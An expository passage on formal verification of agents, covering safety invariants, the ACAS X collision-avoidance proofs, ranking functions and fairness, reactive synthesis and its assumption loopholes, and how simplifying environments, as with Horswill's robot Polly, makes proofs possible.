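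A controller also has to decide when to brake. A system that combines such discrete decisions with continuous motion is called a hybrid system. Suppose the controller chooses every *T* seconds between braking and carrying on at the same speed. Carrying on makes *B* rise, so the controller may do so only if *B* will still be at most zero at the next decision, which requires *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*x* − *vT*). If the robot in the example decides ten times a second, it can carry on only if it has at least 1.1 metres left. With this rule, "*B* ≤ 0" is an invariant of the whole cycle of deciding and moving.

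To find a barrier certificate, designers often choose a general form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and have a solver look for coefficients that satisfy the certificate's conditions. These conditions are the same if the controller is a neural network, but harder to check.

### Aircraft on a collision course

Researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's system for preventing mid-air collisions. ACAS X gives pilots vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It chooses them using a large table of scores, which a computer optimised in advance to make collisions unlikely without alerting pilots too often. The bad event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

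*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) models an encounter between an aircraft with ACAS X and an intruder without it. It assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the equipped aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed, and that the system has exact positions and velocities for both aircraft. It also assumes that the pilot obeys each advisory within a set delay, usually up to five seconds, and with at least a set acceleration, usually a quarter of gravity.

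Each advisory has a safe region, a set of situations in which following the advisory prevents a collision. Suppose the advisory is "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and the pilot responds at once. To comply, the pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climb no slower. The lowest path that complies is a parabola followed by a straight line, so a pilot who obeys will always be on or above it. An intruder that stays below or to the side of the danger zone around every point of this path will therefore not collide with the aircraft.

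*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the resulting theorem in a compact form:

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)*] *nocol*

Here *L* means that the situation is in the safe region for the current advisory. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test *L*, or leaves the old one in place (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that *nocol*, the absence of a collision, holds after every possible run. Jeannin and his co-workers proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They left quantities such as speeds and accelerations as symbols, so the result holds for all values the model allows.

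The theorem applies to any system that keeps to the safe regions, but ACAS X was not designed to do so. The team therefore compared the regions with the table's advisories at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot delay of three seconds, about 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was outside its safe region but another advisory would have been inside its own. The other 97.7% includes points where no available advisory passed the test, so the table was not shown to be safe at all of them.

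In one counterexample, the aircraft were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder was 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the equipped aircraft was climbing at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed it would level off and come within 67 feet of the intruder's height just as the two met. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

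Most of the counterexamples were less alarming. The test required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it for ever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary. The designers of ACAS X told the researchers that the test was too strict. In response, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it so. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on what the researchers assumed about the pilot.

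In one of these, the aircraft were 1,500 feet apart and closing slowly. Both were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and coming down faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent. An instruction to climb at the outset would have avoided the intruder. By the time the pilot could respond to a new advisory, even the strongest climb or descent would not have avoided it.

The argument has gaps even if we accept the assumptions about flight. In the model for safeable advisories, the system has to pick a new safeable advisory at regular intervals. If none existed, the run would end, and the theorem would not cover what happened to the aircraft afterwards. The researchers believed that one would always exist but had not proved it. The comparison with the table also covered only the grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X interpolates and can choose an advisory that is not the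 best at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification.

It is also hard to say how much the proof added to ordinary testing, because the ACAS X team had independently used simulation to find one of the published flaws, a misleading "do not climb" much like the one above. But simulations cover a finite number of encounters, while the safe regions can be used to judge any encounter that fits the model, and the FAA can reuse them when the table changes.

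### Constraint nets

The ACAS X researchers built their model for one system, but Mackworth and Zhang developed a general framework for agents that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. The framework has one language for models and another for specifications.

The models are constraint nets, which are networks of modules. Each module turns the history of its inputs into a history of outputs, and an output can depend only on inputs up to that moment. The designer builds separate nets for the agent's body, its controller and its environment, then connects them. Time and values can be discrete or continuous, so the same model can include a furnace switch and a room temperature.

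The specifications are timed ∀-automata. Each automaton is a machine that reads a trace and moves between its own states, which the designer marks as recurrent, stable or bad. It accepts the trace if, on every possible reading, it either keeps returning to recurrent states forever or eventually stays in stable ones. The designer can add time limits, such as requiring a response within five seconds of a stimulus. These automata can't express some requirements, such as using as little energy as possible over time.

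To verify an agent, the designer attaches to each state of the automaton a condition that must be true of the agent and environment whenever the automaton is in that state. For "never in the stairwell", the automaton needs only a stable state and a bad state, which it enters if the robot falls. The designer attaches to the bad state a condition that nothing can satisfy, and the proof reduces to the invariant argument above.

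Other requirements allow the automaton to spend time in bad states as long as it eventually leaves them. The designer then also needs a function that decreases whenever the automaton is in a bad state and doesn't increase when it is in a stable one. If there are finitely many possible values and time is discrete, a computer can do the verification automatically.

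## How is it proved that the agent reaches its goal and neglects no task?

The invariant from the stairwell proof would also hold for a robot that never moved. To prove that the delivery robot gets a parcel to the right office, the designer must also define a measure of the robot's remaining work and show why it keeps shrinking.

### Ranking functions

A ranking function assigns a number to each state. The number must fall with every step until the robot reaches the goal, and it must not be able to fall for ever. Whole numbers from zero upwards are suitable because a number that starts at 7 can fall at most seven times, whereas positive fractions can keep falling without end, as in 1, ½, ¼, ….

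Consider one delivery to office A. A parcel for A is waiting, the robot has nothing in its hands, and A is the next office it will serve. The controller from the safety proof, which hands over a parcel in the same step as it arrives, has this ranking function:

| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| Robot in office A, empty-handed | 3 |
| Robot in the mail room, empty-handed | 2 |
| Robot in the mail room with the parcel | 1 |
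| Parcel delivered | 0 |

Every step moves the robot one row down the table, so it makes the delivery within three steps. As with an invariant, the designer only has to check single steps, not whole traces.

If older parcels for A are ahead of this one, the designer can use a pair of numbers, the number of older parcels the robot still has to deliver and its rank for the current delivery. To compare two pairs, the designer looks at the first numbers, and at the second only if the first are equal. When the robot hands over one of five older parcels, the pair goes from (5, 1) to (4, 3), which counts as a fall even though the second number has risen. Such pairs can't fall for ever either, because the second number can fall only so many times before the first has to drop. Parcels that arrive later go to the back of the queue and don't affect the pair.

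All of this assumes that the robot keeps taking steps, since a robot with a flat battery delivers nothing, whatever its ranking function. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, call this assumption progress and point out that no interesting liveness property holds without it and that authors often leave it unstated.

A system that moves continuously has no next step, so its measure has to fall continuously. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician who introduced it in 1892. This is a function *V* with two properties:

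- *V*(*s*) is zero at the target and positive in every other state.
- *V* falls as the system moves. If the state changes at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *f*(*s*), this means that ∇*V*(*s*) · *f*(*s*) < 0 everywhere except at the target.

A barrier certificate only has to be non-increasing, whereas a Lyapunov function *V* has to decrease. If *V* also grows without limit as the system gets further from the target, the system approaches the target from any starting state.

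Suppose the robot rolls towards a charging point at a speed in metres per second equal to its distance *x* in metres. Let *V* = *x*². Then *V* changes at the rate −2*x*², which is negative until *x* is zero. Starting four metres away, the robot gets within a centimetre in about six seconds, but it never arrives, because it slows down as it gets closer. To prove arrival, the designer needs a minimum rate at which *V* falls. The thermostat has one, because a cold room warms at the constant rate *k*.

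### Searching for a loop

If the model has finitely many states, a model checker can settle a liveness property without a ranking function. A violation of such a property is an endless trace, and an endless trace through finitely many states must revisit some of them. So if the property can be violated, some violation consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. To check that the robot eventually delivers a certain parcel, the model checker looks for a loop that the robot can reach and repeat without ever delivering the parcel. If there is no such loop, the property holds.

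For a parcel to office B, the model checker finds a single-state loop in which the robot stands in the mail room with the parcel, the door is shut and nothing changes. No controller can remove this loop, so the designer has to decide whether it could happen in the building. If not, the designer can add the fairness assumption □◇*open*, meaning that the door is open infinitely often. The checker then ignores loops in which the door is always shut.

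### Plans that may need several attempts

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan by how certain they are to reach the goal. A weak plan has some chance of reaching it. A strong plan is certain to reach it, whatever the outcome of each action. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error and may repeat the same steps, but reaching the goal always remains possible.

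"Pick up the parcel and step left" is a strong plan for office A. "Pick up the parcel, wait until the door is open and go through" is a strong cyclic plan for office B. If the door could lock permanently, the same plan would be only a weak plan.

A strong plan has a ranking function that falls whatever the environment does. In a strong cyclic plan, only some of the possible outcomes bring the goal closer, so the proof needs a fairness assumption. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an argument that covers every finite model. It assumes that every step that is possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often, and it defines the distance of a state as the length of the shortest route from it to the goal. Because the model is finite, an endless trace must visit some state infinitely often. If that state is at distance *n*, one of the steps from it leads to a state at distance *n* − 1. By the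 fairness assumption, the trace takes that step infinitely often, so it also visits the state at distance *n* − 1 infinitely often. Repeating the argument shows that the trace reaches distance zero, which is the goal.

A similar gap appears in theories that describe agents by their intentions instead of their plans. *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification*, by Singh, criticises earlier theories for assuming that an agent always succeeds before it gives up an intention, which makes success trivial. Singh's own proof of success also uses the agent's know-how, which is based on having available actions that always lead to the intended result.

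### Three controllers for two offices

A robot that serves two offices must also avoid neglecting one for the other. When serving an office, all three controllers below take the oldest parcel for that office first. We first assume that the door is open infinitely often.

Under "Serve A first", the robot picks up a parcel for B only when none is waiting for A. It keeps delivering as long as there is something to deliver. But if a new parcel for A has arrived each time the robot returns to the mail room, it repeats three steps forever (pick up, step left, step back) and never picks up the parcel for B. This can happen even if the door is always open, so no assumption about the door would help. The designer would have to assume that the robot repeatedly finds no parcel for A waiting.

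"Take turns and wait for the door" uses one bit of memory to alternate between the offices when both have parcels waiting. On B's turn, the robot picks up a parcel for B and waits at the door until it can go through. To prove that this controller doesn't neglect A, we can count the moves left before the robot's next delivery there. There are at most six, when the robot has just made a delivery to A and is still there: it must step back to the mail room, pick up a parcel for B, go through the door, come back, pick up a parcel for A and step left. The count never rises, and it stays the same only while the robot is waiting at a shut door. Because the door is open infinitely often, the count reaches zero. The proof for B is similar.

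If the assumption is false and the door jams shut, this controller keeps the robot waiting there forever with a parcel for B. Parcels for A pile up, even though nothing blocks the way to office A.

"Take turns and skip B if the door is shut" is meant to prevent that. On B's turn, the robot picks up a parcel and looks at the door. If the door is shut, it puts the parcel back and serves A. A jammed door now costs A only two steps per delivery, unless it jams while the robot is inside office B. (A button on that side that always opens the door would take care of this.)

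The drawback is that □◇*open* no longer guarantees deliveries to B. Suppose the door is open only while the robot is in office A. The robot picks up a parcel for B, finds the door shut, puts the parcel back, delivers a parcel to A and returns, then repeats this loop forever. The door is open infinitely often, but B never gets a parcel. The loop takes five steps, so a door on a timer with a five-step cycle could cause this.

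| Controller | Enough to protect A | Enough to protect B |
|---|---|---|
| Serve A first | The door is open infinitely often | Also, the robot infinitely often finds no parcel for A waiting |
| Take turns and wait | The door is open infinitely often | The same |
| Take turns and skip | The door always reopens when the robot is in office B | Also, if the robot tries the door infinitely often, it is open on infinitely many of those tries |

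So the choice of controller depends on which assumptions the designer is willing to rely on and which office would suffer if they were false.

### Weak and strong fairness

Two standard conditions help classify cases like these. Here, a task is *possible* when the system could carry it out now, and *done* when the system does so.

- Weak fairness: if the task is possible continuously from some moment on, it happens infinitely often. In symbols, ◇□*possible* → □◇*done*.
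- Strong fairness: if the task is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions, it happens infinitely often. In symbols, □◇*possible* → □◇*done*.

Strong fairness implies weak fairness. A designer can use either condition as a requirement on the agent or as an assumption about the environment. For example, the last entry in the table is an assumption in the style of strong fairness.

Weak fairness can be too weak a requirement. While the robot is carrying a parcel to office A, it can't pick up one for office B. So picking up B's parcel is never continuously possible, and "serve A first" satisfies weak fairness even if it ignores B forever. Strong fairness rules this out, because picking up B's parcel is possible every time the robot returns to the mail room.

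But strong fairness can be too strict. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in rotation. Windows 1 and 2 always have customers. Each round, a customer comes to window 3 just after the clerk starts serving window 1, and leaves just before the clerk finishes with window 2. The clerk could serve this customer when turning from window 1 to window 2, but never does. Because this chance recurs infinitely often, the clerk violates strong fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner suggest that the office manager might reasonably blame the customer rather than the clerk.

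They propose an intermediate condition under which, if a request persists from some moment on and the agent has infinitely many chances to meet it, the agent must meet it. This suits the delivery robot, since parcels wait until they are delivered. It also needs much less memory. According to a result they cite from Fischer and Paterson, a strongly fair clerk with *n* windows needs at least *n*! states of memory, whereas simple rotation needs only *n*. For 20 windows, that is more than two billion billion states compared with 20.

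Van Glabbeek and Höfner are much more suspicious of fairness as an assumption about the environment. In one of their examples, Bob keeps phoning Alice, and each time she could answer or do something else, such as eat an apple. The usual fairness assumptions imply that she eventually answers, even though she may never want to speak to him again. They think such assumptions are justified in special cases, such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel, since no protocol could work if the channel failed for ever. In other cases they recommend a weaker assumption, justness, under which unrelated events can't hold a component up for ever. For example, Alice and Bob's endless calls in London can't stop someone in Paris from eating a croissant.

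The robot's door is somewhere between these cases. Assuming that it keeps opening is reasonable if people use it every day, but not if someone in office B has decided to keep the robot out.

### When randomness can replace a fairness assumption

If the door opens at random, the designer may not need a separate fairness assumption. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, compare randomness with the assumption that if an agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. When the goal is to reach some state in a model with finitely many states, a controller with finite memory reaches it with probability one exactly when it reaches it in every trace that satisfies the assumption. The exact probabilities don't matter, as long as every outcome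 in the model has some chance of occurring.

This solves the problem with the controller that skips B. A door that opens at random might be shut every time the robot tries it, but the probability of this continuing forever is zero.

For more complicated goals, assuming that a system chooses at random guarantees more than assuming that it is fair. Aminof and his co-authors give the example of a system that moves between left, middle and right, and can go either way from the middle. The goal is to be on the left and then on the left again two steps later. A system that chooses at random will eventually do this with probability one. A system that is only assumed to be fair could repeat left, middle, right, middle forever. It would make both possible moves from the middle infinitely often, which satisfies the fairness assumption, but it would never reach the goal.

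The same problem could arise if the delivery robot towed a long trolley and needed the door to be open for three moments in a row. Suppose the door keeps repeating the pattern open, open, shut, shut. Every possible change (open to open, open to shut, shut to shut and shut to open) occurs infinitely often, so the trace is fair, but the trolley never gets through.

A designer might simplify the goal by adding a counter to the state that records how long the door has been open, but this makes the fairness assumption stronger. If the door keeps opening for two moments but never for three, the state "open for two moments" now occurs infinitely often without ever leading to "open for three moments", although it could, so the trace no longer counts as fair. A proof about the enlarged model would therefore show that the trolley gets through, even though the original assumption doesn't guarantee it.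 Aminof and his co-authors found that three published papers relied on a construction of this kind, which is correct for random environments but not for the fairness assumption the papers stated.

In a model with infinitely many states, even randomness may not be enough to guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. If the mail room has unlimited space and parcels arrive faster on average than the robot can deliver them, the robot always has a chance of clearing the pile but may well never do so.

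### Computing a controller from its specification

In reactive synthesis, a program computes the controller from the specification, whereas in the methods described so far the designer writes the controller and then tries to prove something about it. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns, and looks for a strategy for the agent that satisfies the specification however the environment plays.

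For a goal such as delivering one parcel, this works as follows:

1. Start with the set of states in which the robot has delivered the parcel.
2. Add every state in which the robot has a move that leads into the set, whatever the environment does in response.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.

If the set includes the starting state, the robot can guarantee a delivery by always making the move that led the program to add its current state to the set. A state's rank is the number of the round in which the program added it, so the program produces a ranking function along with the controller.

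When the robot holds a parcel for office B, the state with the door open joins the set in the first round. The state with the door shut never joins, because the environment can always keep the door shut. The program therefore reports that the specification is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it.

The usual response is to add an environment assumption and ask for a controller that satisfies "assumption → guarantee". Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) showed in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* how to compute a suitable assumption automatically. Their algorithm first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible, then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. For the robot, a condition on the door's opening would be enough.

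Synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of a specification in full temporal logic. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), in which both the assumptions and the guarantees consist of safety conditions and conditions that must hold infinitely often. Synthesis time then grows only with the square of the size of the model.

### Agents that falsify their own assumptions

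Suppose a controller must satisfy "if the door is open infinitely often, the robot eventually delivers every parcel", and the model allows the robot to wedge a parcel against the door. A robot that jams the door shut permanently satisfies this specification without delivering anything else, even to office A, because the implication is true whenever its assumption is false.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises a team's owners to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

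Real tools produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, ran a synthesis tool called Slugs on a small maze in which two robots share a narrow passage. The specification required one robot to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It assumed that the other robot would keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners, and would therefore always clear the passage eventually. In the resulting controller, the first robot waits for the other to go to the upper part of the maze, then moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can't get back to that corner, so the assumption fails, and the first robot satisfies its specification without continuing to visit its own two corners.

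In such a case, the proof is correct but the specification is wrong. The designer thought of the assumption as a fact about the world, but the agent can satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check that designers can run in advance to find the positions from which a system could falsify its safety assumptions.

GR(1) tools often also include a partial safeguard: the agent must respect its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has respected its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give an example in which this can fail. The assumptions are that a client sends requests infinitely often and never repeats a request until the server has granted it. By granting nothing, the server can force the client to break one of these assumptions. The safeguard prevents this if the server has to grant each request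 in the next step, because the server would break its guarantee first. It doesn't prevent this if the server only has to grant each request eventually, because there is then no moment at which the server has broken its guarantee.

### Closing the loophole

One remedy is to be stricter about what counts as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. "The door is open infinitely often" fails this test if the robot can jam the door. The designer could replace it with □◇(*open* ∨ *jammed*), where *jammed* means that the robot is holding the door shut. This means that the door keeps opening unless the robot keeps interfering with it. The robot can no longer make the assumption false by jamming the door, so it violates the specification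 if it jams the door and neglects its parcels. The designer can still use ordinary synthesis tools for "assumption → guarantee" with an assumption of this kind. However, checking whether a temporal-logic formula qualifies is as hard as synthesis itself.

Majumdar and his co-authors keep the assumption unchanged and restrict the agent. The agent must act so that, at every point in every possible history, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm produces a robot that lets the other robot through the passage before going through itself, so that both keep reaching their corners. The algorithm's running time still grows with the square of the size of the model.

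This restriction can't be added to the specification as another formula, because a formula defines a fixed set of acceptable traces, and here whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the controller allows. For example, a trace in which the door stays shut for ever is acceptable if the door could have opened at any time, but not if the robot had jammed it.

Preventing sabotage still leaves other kinds of bad behaviour. Bloem and colleagues list four aims for a synthesized system:

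- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees if the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: fulfil them as well as possible even if the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if success isn't certain, still try.
- Cooperate: allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

Standard synthesis achieves only the first. To illustrate laziness, they imagine a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them without violating its specification. They also survey existing methods and argue that each falls short of at least one of the four aims.

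### Doing the best that is possible

Standard synthesis returns no controller if it can't guarantee success. A designer who has no assumption about the door therefore gets no controller for office B, even though waiting at the door would be better than doing nothing.

In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin make this precise by comparing strategies. One strategy dominates another if, among the environments that enforce the assumption, it succeeds against every one that the other does and at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. For example, the robot's strategy of waiting at the door with the parcel and going through when it opens dominates the strategy of never picking the parcel up.

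Best-effort strategies always exist, and whenever the goal can be guaranteed, every best-effort strategy guarantees it. Finding one has the same worst-case complexity as standard synthesis. The algorithm combines the solutions to several games. The agent uses a strategy that forces success in states where it has one. In other states, it follows a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated, considering only moves after which the environment can still satisfy the assumption.

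The restriction to environments that enforce the assumption is essential. In one example, the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship. Under the port's rules, his captors will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting, or if he hasn't finished when the ship leaves. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. He can't guarantee that he will survive until then, so his best effort is to keep loading. But a program that looked for an undominated strategy for the implication "if the rules hold, C-3PO survives until his rescue" could return a strategy of loading nothing, which is certain to get him dismantled under the actual rules. This strategy is undominated only because the comparison includes an imaginary port where the rules are broken in a way that favours droids who refuse to work.

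Proving that a strategy is best-effort is still much weaker than proving that the parcels will be delivered. It shows that the robot does nothing that needlessly reduces its chances, but if the door never opens, office B gets no parcels. There may also be several best-effort strategies that succeed in different environments, and the definition doesn't rank them.

Some recent methods use what the agent observes as it runs. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which deals with tasks that end, considers a robot that can't guarantee visits to all the rooms on its list. It can guarantee either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5, depending on a choice the environment makes, so under the paper's method the robot waits to see that choice before committing to a pair. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) computes a separate strategy for each set of assumptions that might hold, then monitors the environment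 and mixes the strategies accordingly. The delivery robot could then wait at the door while the door seems to be working and concentrate on office A when the door seems to have jammed. The number of strategies doubles with each assumption, so ten assumptions require 1,024. And since no finite observation can refute "the door is open infinitely often", the robot can never be sure that the door has jammed.

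### When the environment contains other agents

The door may have its own controller, with a separate proof. Combining the two proofs by using each designer's guarantee as the other's assumption is circular. Abadi and Lamport (1990) showed in *Composing Specifications* that such reasoning often works for safety but can fail for liveness.

Suppose the robot pushes the door only after the door has closed on it, and the door closes on the robot only after the robot has pushed it. Then neither event ever happens, because one of them would have to come first. Now suppose the robot eventually goes up to the door if the door eventually opens, and the door eventually opens if the robot eventually goes up to it. Each may wait forever for the other, in which case both satisfy their specifications but no parcel ever reaches office B. Abadi and Lamport proved that the circular argument is valid under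 certain conditions, mainly that the environment assumptions are safety properties. The guarantees may still include liveness.

If people share the building, the designer can't fix their strategy in advance, and asking them to follow one routine would be impractical. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) uses templates, which describe a family of strategies with a few local rules. The rules forbid some actions, allow others only finitely often, and require the agent to keep choosing from certain groups of actions if it keeps having the opportunity. The method computes one template for the human, which covers every way of cooperating, and another for the robot, whose strategies all succeed if the human cooperates. For office B, the human's template might only require people not to keep the door shut for ever while the robot is waiting.

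## How does simplifying the environment make proof possible?

The building's owners could remove the door to office B. The model would then need 48 states instead of 96, and a robot that picks up a parcel for B and steps right would be certain to deliver it. The proof would no longer need the fairness assumption that people will keep opening the door.

The designer can also reduce the model to 48 states without changing the building, by leaving the door out of the description. But the door still exists, so the smaller model has to allow for the robot failing to get through whenever it tries to step right. In this model the robot can stay in the mail room forever, so the designer can't prove that it delivers anything to B. If the designer forgets to include the failed attempts, the proof succeeds but applies only to a building with no door.

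Changing the environment can make an assumption true, whereas a coarser description of it only leaves details out. *Designing Agents* gives examples of both. Factory robots can do sophisticated work because engineers have arranged the factory to suit them, but they may be useless anywhere else. The designer of a driverless car can leave the road as it is and classify everything on it as road, another car or something to avoid. The car can only steer, accelerate and brake, so finer distinctions often make no difference to what it should do.

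### Changing the environment

Kirsh, in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, lists three ways a creature can improve its chances: adapting to its surroundings, moving to new ones, or changing the ones it has. Confining driverless taxis to a mapped district, perhaps only in dry weather, is closest to moving, because the roads stay the same but the cars drive only where their designers expect the assumptions to hold. Engineers call such a set of permitted conditions an operational design domain. A proof can use these conditions as premises, but someone has to make sure the car stays within them. This is easier for a district boundary than for dry weather, because rain can start halfway through a journey.

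Kirsh represents a task as a graph whose nodes are states and whose links are actions. Redesigning the environment can remove states, add or remove actions, or change what an action leads to. For the delivery robot, taking away the door removes states, and a button beside the door would add an action. A locked gate in front of the stairwell would change the result of stepping left from office A, so that the robot stays where it is. No controller could then make the robot fall, so the safety proof would no longer depend on the controller.

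Other changes leave the graph as it is but make the task easier to think about. If the owners painted each office a different colour, the robot would have the same states and actions but could more easily tell where it was. This wouldn't shorten the proof, but it would make the premise that the robot knows its position easier to believe.

A change that helps with one task can do harm elsewhere. Kirsh's example is an animal that leaves a good nutcracking stone where it will next be needed, which saves searching but may attract predators. Similarly, the door that the owners removed for the robot may have been a fire door, in which case a fire could now spread more easily.

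Many helpful features of an environment last only because people maintain them. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) use "lifeworld" to mean an environment together with the customs of those who act in it. One of their examples is sterility in a hospital. Staff can't see whether an instrument is sterile, so they rely on conventions. They treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin, and they disinfect surfaces on a schedule whether or not the surfaces seem dirty. They would keep disinfecting even if the hospital temporarily had no patients.

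Such a convention works like an invariant, but people's habits maintain it rather than the agent's program. For example, a hospital robot could assume that wrapped instruments are sterile, and its designer could use that assumption to prove that the robot never hands a surgeon a dirty instrument. If someone put a used instrument back in its wrapper, the assumption would be false and the robot could not see the mistake.

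Agre and Horswill also list customs that stop tasks from interfering with one another. People do different jobs in different places or at different times, keep enough tools for everyone, and use tools that return to a normal state after each job, as a screwdriver does. A designer can verify tasks separately if they can't affect each other. For example, if two delivery robots with 96 states each work on separate floors, the designer can check each robot alone, for 192 states in total, but if they share a corridor, the designer may have to consider up to 96 × 96 = 9,216 combinations.

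### Habitats

Most environments have useful features that nobody put there for the agent's benefit. In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, Horswill (1995) developed a method for finding which of these features an agent relies on and what it relies on them for. He uses the word "habitat" for the set of environments in which an agent works.

The method derives a specialised agent from a more general one in small steps. Each step replaces part of the agent with something cheaper and comes with a constraint *C* on the environment. The designer proves that the agents before and after the step behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies *C*. If the general agent is *g*, the specialised agent is *s*, and the steps need constraints *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, then

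*H*(*s*) ⊇ *H*(*g*) ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

where *H* stands for an agent's habitat and each *C* for the set of environments that satisfy the constraint. In words, the specialised agent works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, because a constraint may be stricter than necessary, or because the specialised agent may succeed where the general one fails.

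Horswill applied this to Polly, a robot that gave simple tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory. Polly steered with one black-and-white camera. It searched each column of the image from the bottom up until it found a pixel with visible texture. Polly treated everything below that pixel as free floor and turned towards the side where the free floor reached highest. This worked because the laboratory's carpet looked blank from the height of the camera, while furniture, walls and people's legs did not.

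The general method in this case is stereo vision. Two cameras photograph the scene, a program matches features between the images and calculates how far away each one is, and the robot heads for the side with more room. Horswill gets from there to Polly's method in three steps:

1. The robot only compares distances, so it doesn't need them in metres. Any measure that always increases with distance will do. This step depends on the task and requires nothing of the environment.
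2. Height in the image can replace distance if the floor is flat, every obstacle rests on it, and no obstacle overhangs its base. Suppose a camera with focal length *f* points straight ahead from a height *h*. A point on the floor at distance *n* then appears *fh*/*n* below the centre of the image, so more distant points appear higher up. Polly's camera pointed somewhat downwards, but the same relationship holds.
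3. A texture detector can replace a general obstacle detector if the floor has no visible texture, obstacles do, and the lighting is even.

The second constraint rules out a table whose top sticks out beyond its legs. The near edge of the top appears higher in the image than the floor beneath it, so the robot would overestimate its distance from the table.

The third constraint allows the carpet to have a fine weave. Horswill proved that any linear filter works if it responds only to patterns coarser than the weave looks at the closest viewing distance. The weave looks even finer from further away or at an angle, so the filter still doesn't respond to it. The choice of edge detector therefore doesn't matter much, as long as the detector meets this condition.

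The general method also has hidden assumptions. A stereo system can't match features on a blank carpet, so it has to assume that the surface between the features it can detect is flat. That assumption is usually right in offices, but if the edge of a cliff were as blank as the carpet, the system would miss the drop.

Horswill analysed Polly's route-finding in the same way. A general planner would search for a path through every position and orientation the robot could have. The laboratory is a network of corridors, so a planner only needs to choose a direction at each junction. The junctions form a four-by-two grid, so the robot doesn't have to plan at all. It can go east if its goal is further east, north if it is further north, and so on. The total number of blocks left to travel, east–west plus north–south, falls with each corridor, so it serves as a ranking function. The robot doesn't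 need to remember which direction it chose, because it is already facing that way.

### Where Polly failed

Polly had given more than a hundred tours by the spring of 1993. Horswill (1994), in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes*, describes five endurance runs, the longest of which lasted 90 minutes. Three went perfectly until someone stopped the robot. To test the predicted habitat, he also took Polly to other floors of the building and to Brown University, without changing any settings in its steering program. It worked on most of the floors and in much of the department at Brown, but he recorded several kinds of failure:

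| Place | What went wrong with the assumptions | What Polly did |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth floor and basement | Shiny tiles reflected the ceiling lights | Treated the reflections as obstacles, and could back into a wall to avoid them |
| Floors with several carpets | The edge between two carpets looked like an obstacle | Stayed in the strip between the edge and the wall |
| Seventh floor, in the morning | Sunlight from office doors fell across the corridor | Stopped and looked for a way round, and once grazed a doorway |
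| Seventh floor, with new lights | One stretch of corridor became too dark | Veered away, lost sight of a wall, and turned as if it had reached a junction |
| Laboratory | Some objects were as bright as the carpet | Could not distinguish them from the floor |
| Brown University | Dim light hid the line between wall and carpet | Sometimes drove into a wall |

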